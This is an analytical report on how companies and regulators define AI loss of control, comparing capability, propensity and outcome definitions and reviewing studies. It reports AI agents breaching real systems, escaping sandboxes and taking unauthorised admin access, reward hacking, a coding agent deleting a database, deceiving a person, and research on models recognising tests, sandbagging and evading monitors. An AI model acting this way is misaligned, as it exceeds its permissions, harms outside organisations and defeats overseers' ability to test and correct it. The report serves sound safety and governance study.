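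Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's breaches and AISI's tests, presumably with much the same abilities. The breaches suggest weak situational awareness, because the model mistook real systems for a simulation. They went unnoticed for a long time, but apparently because nobody was checking. AISI's tests are better evidence of stealth, because Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person, though that person was an outsider and not someone overseeing the model.

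### Loss of control or a security failure?

People involved in the incidents have mostly described them in terms other than loss of control. Anthropic blamed a configuration error. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments, but it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, not the OECD's official view. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the police, as it would any other crime. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

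OpenAI called its agents' behaviour misaligned and described the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. It blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and accepted that its security had been too weak.

Others considered the hack more significant. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called it "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

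One way to judge the security explanation is to ask whether better security alone would have prevented the incident. It would have prevented Anthropic's breaches, because the models were attacking the targets they believed they had been given. If those targets had been simulations, no real system would have been breached. "Configuration error" is therefore a fair description, but it doesn't explain why none of the models in the affected runs recognized the systems as real in time to avoid a breach.

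The explanation works less well for OpenAI's agents. A perfectly sealed environment would have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they would still have been trying to get out. When OpenAI fixed one set of flaws, the agents found others. The explanation also works less well for AISI's agents, because no barrier failed. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and they misused it.

OpenAI's best evidence that this was an outlier comes from tests after the incident. With the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. But if a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. That might be enough to start a similar attack, since one agent found the credentials that hundreds of others used. However, most of the 700 joined an attack that was already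 under way, and many of them might never have thought of it without the message board.

Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the first two disclosures that they did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report followed in August, and The Next Web says Meta disclosed a similar breakout. With four organisations affected in one summer, it is harder to treat each case as an isolated mistake, though all involved unusual tests rather than ordinary customer use.

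There is also little evidence of how far the agents would have gone. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a limited set of questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this and to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

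## Does the category describe capabilities, propensities or outcomes, and why do bodies choose differently?

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could establish what OpenAI's agents did (an outcome) and much of what they were able to do (a capability), but not how much further they would have gone (a propensity). Each requires a different kind of evidence. Definitions of loss of control differ largely because some are based on outcomes, some on capabilities and some on propensities.

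### Sorting the definitions

Autonomous replication and adaptation is the clearest case of a capability, because a model can have it without ever using it. xAI's 2025 model card relies mostly on propensities, such as how often a model lies under pressure. The International AI Safety Report defines an outcome, in which an AI system is outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain control.

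Most other definitions are hybrids. The EU Code starts from an outcome, lists capabilities and propensities that might cause it, and has companies set their risk tiers by capability. Anthropic's threshold for models in high-stakes settings combines a moderate ability to act covertly with how much people rely on the model and what it can access.

| Definition | Mainly describes | What else it includes |
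|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Capability | Severe harm, in OpenAI's version |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Capability | The measured pace of research |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Capability | Propensity, when Google decides whether to accept the risk |
| Google, acceleration of AI research | The effect of using a model | Capability, indirectly |
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Capability and affordances | The size of the possible harm |
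| xAI, 2025 model card | Propensity | Capabilities, under a separate heading |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Behaviour | Harm, in one item |
| EU Code of Practice | Outcome | Capabilities and propensities, as causes |
| International AI Safety Report | Outcome | The cost of regaining control |
| California, loss-of-control incident | Outcome | An injury or death |
| Stix and colleagues, three grades | Outcome | How hard the harm is to interrupt |

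The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't fit the three types well because most of the items it lists are acts, such as breaking an operator's rule. A single act is evidence of a propensity but doesn't establish one, and it may have no lasting effect.

Release decisions can also combine capability and propensity. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Either finding would be weak support alone, because a model of equal ability could behave worse, and a model that behaved equally well could have a new ability that made its rare lapses much more harmful. The argument also depends on the assessment of Fable 5 being right.

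### What a test of ability can settle

Evaluators can measure a capability before it harms anyone, which is very useful to a company deciding whether to release a model. If a model can't move its files to another machine even with expert help, evaluators also don't need to find out whether it would try.

In practice, evaluators rarely reach that certainty. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, tests can't yet rule out a particular harmful ability or behaviour, and people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. A model can also hide an ability by sandbagging, so even a measure of capability depends partly on propensity.

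A capability threshold also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose evaluators test whether 20 leading models can rent a server and keep a program running on it. In the first year, two models pass, so a regulator knows which ones to examine. Three years later, all 20 pass. The danger may be greater, but the test no longer distinguishes between the models. Evaluators could raise the threshold, but this wouldn't show which models are likely to misuse the ability they all have.

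Crossing a capability threshold also doesn't show how much risk there is. Amazon sets its thresholds at capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, gives this wording zero on two measures of how precisely a company states its tolerance for risk, because Amazon attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. The criticism is sound and applies to many other capability thresholds, though the score is harsh because nobody has reliable probabilities for these scenarios.

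### What a test of behaviour can settle

If all 20 models can run a program on a rented server, a test of that capability can't distinguish between them. It then becomes more useful to test their propensity to do it unasked, which may still differ.

However, a model's propensities depend on its setting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The same model might therefore pass or fail a propensity threshold depending on which instructions the evaluators chose. Further training can also change the tendency, and customers write instructions that the developer never tested.

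The evidence is also less useful if a model can tell that it is being tested. The model might behave better than usual, or worse if it believes that nothing in a simulation can hurt anyone. Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations while believing roughly this.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed a model a transcript and asked it up to five two-choice questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live service. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

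They summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well be better at this.

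Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-5.4 almost never judged some coding and office tasks to be tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when asked where the same transcripts came from.

The upper limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers didn't test. A model could have concealed its awareness by giving wrong answers. The transcripts of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's traffic. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, though the researchers developed a partial correction.

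A model that recognises tests imperfectly might still defeat them by misbehaving only when a session is clearly real. It would look safe in nearly every test, including those it failed to identify.

Developers' own reports confirm that models notice tests. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness are "significant, and not always verbalized". People who read only a model's written reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

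The measurements don't always agree. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more likely than its recent predecessors to mention that it might be in a test. Results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident those results were wrong. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness. It adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

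There is also evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered internal signals associated with test awareness and saw changes in models' safety-related behaviour. Their own benchmark doesn't measure this effect, so a high score shows only that a model could adjust its behaviour during tests.

### Why outcomes come too late

People ultimately care about outcomes. A definition based on an outcome can also cover a danger that nobody foresaw, because nobody has to guess which ability or tendency will cause it. But a company can't wait to see whether people lose control of a model before deciding whether to release it.

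A company that starts from outcomes therefore has to translate them into something it can test. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared five developers' safety frameworks with the EU Code and described Meta's approach as outcome-based. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes, maps how they could come about, and then tests whether a model has the capabilities to make them possible. Its process ends with a capability test, much like the other developers' processes. Starting from outcomes mainly affects which capabilities Meta tests. It chose outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so its tests don't cover loss of control.

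A good record can also be misleading. Mowshowitz warns that people tend to lower their estimate of a risk each year that no disaster happens, even if the risk is rising. A year without a disaster might mean that models are safe, or that few of them had the access needed to do serious damage.

### A one-in-a-million chance

*The Singapore Consensus* recommends assessing propensities along with capabilities to judge how likely a capability is to cause harm. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why.

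Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a certain harmful act in any session, and the sessions are independent. The chance of no attempt in a million sessions is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The chance of at least one attempt is therefore about 63%. It would be about 10% in 100,000 sessions and almost 100% in 10 million.

Few evaluators would detect such a rare tendency. They would need about three million trials without an attempt to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

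Whether this rate is acceptable depends on what the model can do. If only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, the chance of at least one success in a million sessions is about 0.1%. If a later version has the same propensity but succeeds in half its attempts, that chance rises to about 39%. A capability test would show a large difference between the two versions where a propensity test would show none, but its result would be equally alarming for a model that never made an attempt.

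Real sessions are not fully independent, because copies of a model share the same weights and one unusual instruction might trigger the same behaviour in thousands of them. For the same average rate of misbehaviour, this makes it less likely that any copy misbehaves, but much more likely that many do at once. Agents can also affect each other directly, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

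In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to combine these kinds of evidence into one number in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They were influenced by criminology, where some theories attribute harmful conduct to a combination of motivation, ability and weak control.

They divided the risk of losing control into three factors and 13 narrower aspects:

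- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy
- **Harm-enabling capability:** autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction
- **Monitoring evasion:** situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of monitors

They measured the aspects with 29 tasks. For sandbagging, for example, they asked a model questions about hazardous subjects twice, telling it once that it was under evaluation and once that it was in unmonitored use. A lower score under evaluation suggested that it was hiding what it knew. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the aspects within each factor, and multiplied the three averages:

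score = motive × capability × evasion

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and they look small partly because each is a product of fractions. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score about 0.17, and one with 0.39 would score about 0.06.

To check whether the score predicted anything, Huang and colleagues ran each model through 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could kill another agent's processes and describe this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the model took the harmful action and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, didn't catch it.

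Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 across model-scenario pairs. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models but only about a third between pairs. The score is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what one of them will do in a particular situation. The sample of models is also small, and by a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

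The results partly support the idea that capability becomes less useful for telling models apart. Knowledge relevant to weapons varied little, with scores from 0.58 to 0.74, but autonomy and hacking ability still varied considerably. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Most models could recognise monitoring (average situational awareness score 0.71), but they were much less inclined to sandbag (0.18) or sabotage a monitor (0.21).

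The study also shows that propensities change easily. In three Qwen models, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive scores by 18% to 33%. Retraining another Qwen model to reduce its three worst tendencies cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate further, to 22%.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulations instead of real losses of control, and that simply multiplying the factors may miss how they interact. A more serious problem is that some prompts pushed models towards the harmful act. In one scenario, the agent was instructed to save dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. A model that did so was following a bad instruction and hadn't necessarily shown a motive of its own. If some of the 29 tasks also reward obedience, the correlation may partly reflect how obedient the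 models are.

Some of the motive tasks are also questionable. A model scores higher for curiosity, and so for misaligned motive, if it asks a clarifying question about an ambiguous request, even though most users would want it to ask.

The score is also zero if any factor is zero, because the factors are multiplied. An agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake, in plain view, would score zero even if the staff couldn't stop it in time, because it has no misaligned motive and evades nobody. The score is therefore a better measure of a model working against people than of loss of control in general. The study's three proprietary models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also well behind their developers' leading models by the time it appeared.

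### Apollo's case for managing access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research respond to these difficulties by focusing on factors outside the model. They think researchers don't yet understand the role of capabilities and propensities in loss of control well enough for governments to base decisions on them. They recommend managing three factors instead: a system's deployment context, which is its purpose and the environment it works in; its affordances; and its permissions, which determine what it may do with those affordances.

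Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to help order medicines. Under this approach, the hospital would first decide whether the setting was high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It would then ask whether the agent needed each tool and consider everything each tool made possible. Finally, it would grant only the permissions the task required. For example, the agent might prepare orders that only a pharmacist could send.

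The hospital can do this without knowing anything about the agent's motives. The same limits help against ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if researchers solve misalignment. Withholding permission to delete would probably have been enough to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's database.

Limits on access are less reliable against very capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access that nobody had given them. Stix and colleagues also anticipate future systems manipulating users into granting more access. They expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems more widely and give them broader permissions, so organisations may find these limits harder to maintain as models become more powerful.

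The hospital would therefore also need to know how capable its agent was. Managing access is a good way to reduce risk under uncertainty, but it works best alongside capability tests. It also doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because customers will choose most of the permissions.

### The reasons that bodies give

Some bodies have explained their choices. OpenAI will track a category closely only if the capability is measurable, which favours abilities with established tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, its process also considers legal and policy mandates. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 policy for a similar reason, saying it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The EU Code's drafters said that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which helps explain why they defined loss of control as an outcome.

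Google's explanation is less complete. The company said it based the risk domains in its 2025 framework on early research into where severe harm was most likely, but the Future of Life Institute found that the framework didn't describe a formal method for choosing them.

### The reasons that can only be inferred

The bodies' stated reasons don't fully explain why their definitions differ. The purpose of each document probably explains the most, because people can use a definition only if they have the evidence it requires when they need to make a decision.

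| Purpose | Evidence available at the time | Definition that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a model | Test results | Capability, with some evidence of propensity |
| Setting a legal duty to manage risk | Tests and company records | An outcome to prevent, with measurable tiers |
| Reporting an incident | Events that have happened | An outcome or a specific act |
| Summarising the science for governments | Published research | A broad outcome |

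The bodies also have different threats in mind. An AI company has reason to worry about models that speed up its own research, while California's legislators were more concerned with mass injury and damage.

The EU Code defines loss of control as an outcome but requires capability-based tiers, probably in part because its legal mandate, the AI Act, ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities".

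Bodies probably took some of their wording from other documents. New York's law closely follows California's, and the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both led by Yoshua Bengio, used the same central phrase in their 2025 definitions. Meta and OpenAI both consider whether a risk is plausible and "net new", which suggests that one borrowed from the other or that both used a common source. Stix and colleagues also found that definitions differ on how advanced an AI system must be. Some writers associate loss of control with superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. A definition from debates about superintelligence is unlikely to suit a report on a coding agent.

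Commercial interest may also matter, though it is the hardest reason to establish. A company benefits from thresholds that its models don't reach and from categories that are cheap to test. When OpenAI moved replication to a list with no thresholds, it reduced its obligations, but it also gave a substantive reason. Anthropic dropped its threshold for entry-level research two weeks after saying that this capability was becoming harder to rule out. But in November 2026, it told investors that it had met its threshold for acceleration, which suggests that avoiding thresholds wasn't its only aim. That disclosure doesn't prove good faith, because companies have legal duties to disclose risks to investors. Commercial pressure could influence when a company revises a threshold and how strictly it words it, but the public record doesn't show that it determines which type of definition a company chooses.

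### What one assessment leaves out

A company can follow its own framework and never test for a danger that another company takes seriously. In its December 2025 comparison of frameworks, METR listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most commonly covered threats. Only some frameworks covered autonomous replication or models that pretend to share their developers' goals. For example, Magic, a developer of coding models, included replication, but Amazon did not.

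The table below applies several of these schemes to three hypothetical models, using the versions that METR and the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025.

| Hypothetical model | OpenAI | Amazon | Magic | xAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself and persists, but is poor at AI research | No threshold | Not covered | Covered | Only if it shows worrying propensities | Covered |
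| Automates AI research and always obeys | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not named | Covered as a possible cause |
| Lies often, but has few dangerous abilities | No threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, but lying alone can't define a risk tier |

Amazon's framework didn't require it to test for replication. If Amazon had built the first model, it could have reported truthfully that the model was below every threshold in the framework, and a reader might have taken this to mean that the model posed little risk of loss of control. Amazon might still have tested for replication voluntarily, since a framework sets out what a company commits to do and doesn't stop it from doing more.

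Frameworks also differ in how they deal with dangers nobody has listed. The EU Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to identify new threats. The Future of Life Institute found no explicit process for identifying unknown risks in xAI's framework. It also found no measures in Anthropic's framework for finding new areas of risk before release, though it noted that Anthropic's adversarial testing could still reveal them.

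The largest gaps were at companies with no public framework. The Future of Life Institute found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in November 2025. Huang and colleagues have since tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so outsiders with access to a model can partly fill such gaps. But outsiders usually test a model after its release and can't require the developer to act on the results.

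### One definition or several?

Stix and colleagues argue that without a clear, common definition, people could raise the alarm over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. A shared definition would make it easier to compare companies' assessments and to combine incident reports from different countries.

A single definition would have to serve incompatible purposes. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a definition that applies before anyone is injured, while regulators need more than a description of a capability to decide whether an incident has happened. A definition broad enough for every purpose would probably resemble the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which is so broad that it covers a chatbot that writes too many words.

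Other industries haven't agreed on a single meaning either. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in aviation and space can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a remote pilot being unable to command a drone, or a space station drifting after a collision. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. These industries still have strong safety rules, probably because each rule makes clear which meaning applies.

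Alternatively, each body could keep its own definition and publish how it relates to the others. A company could state whether its threshold describes a capability, a propensity or an outcome, and which parts of the EU Code's definition it leaves out. OpenAI has partly done this by writing a separate framework for regulators that uses the Code's terms. These comparisons would need regular updates. Within about four months of METR's comparison, Anthropic and Google had both replaced the versions it covered.

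Separate definitions, with a published guide to how they correspond, are better for release decisions because companies and researchers are still learning what to measure. The case for a shared definition is much stronger for incident reports, because totals from different places can't be usefully compared if each place counts different events, as the EU and California do now.
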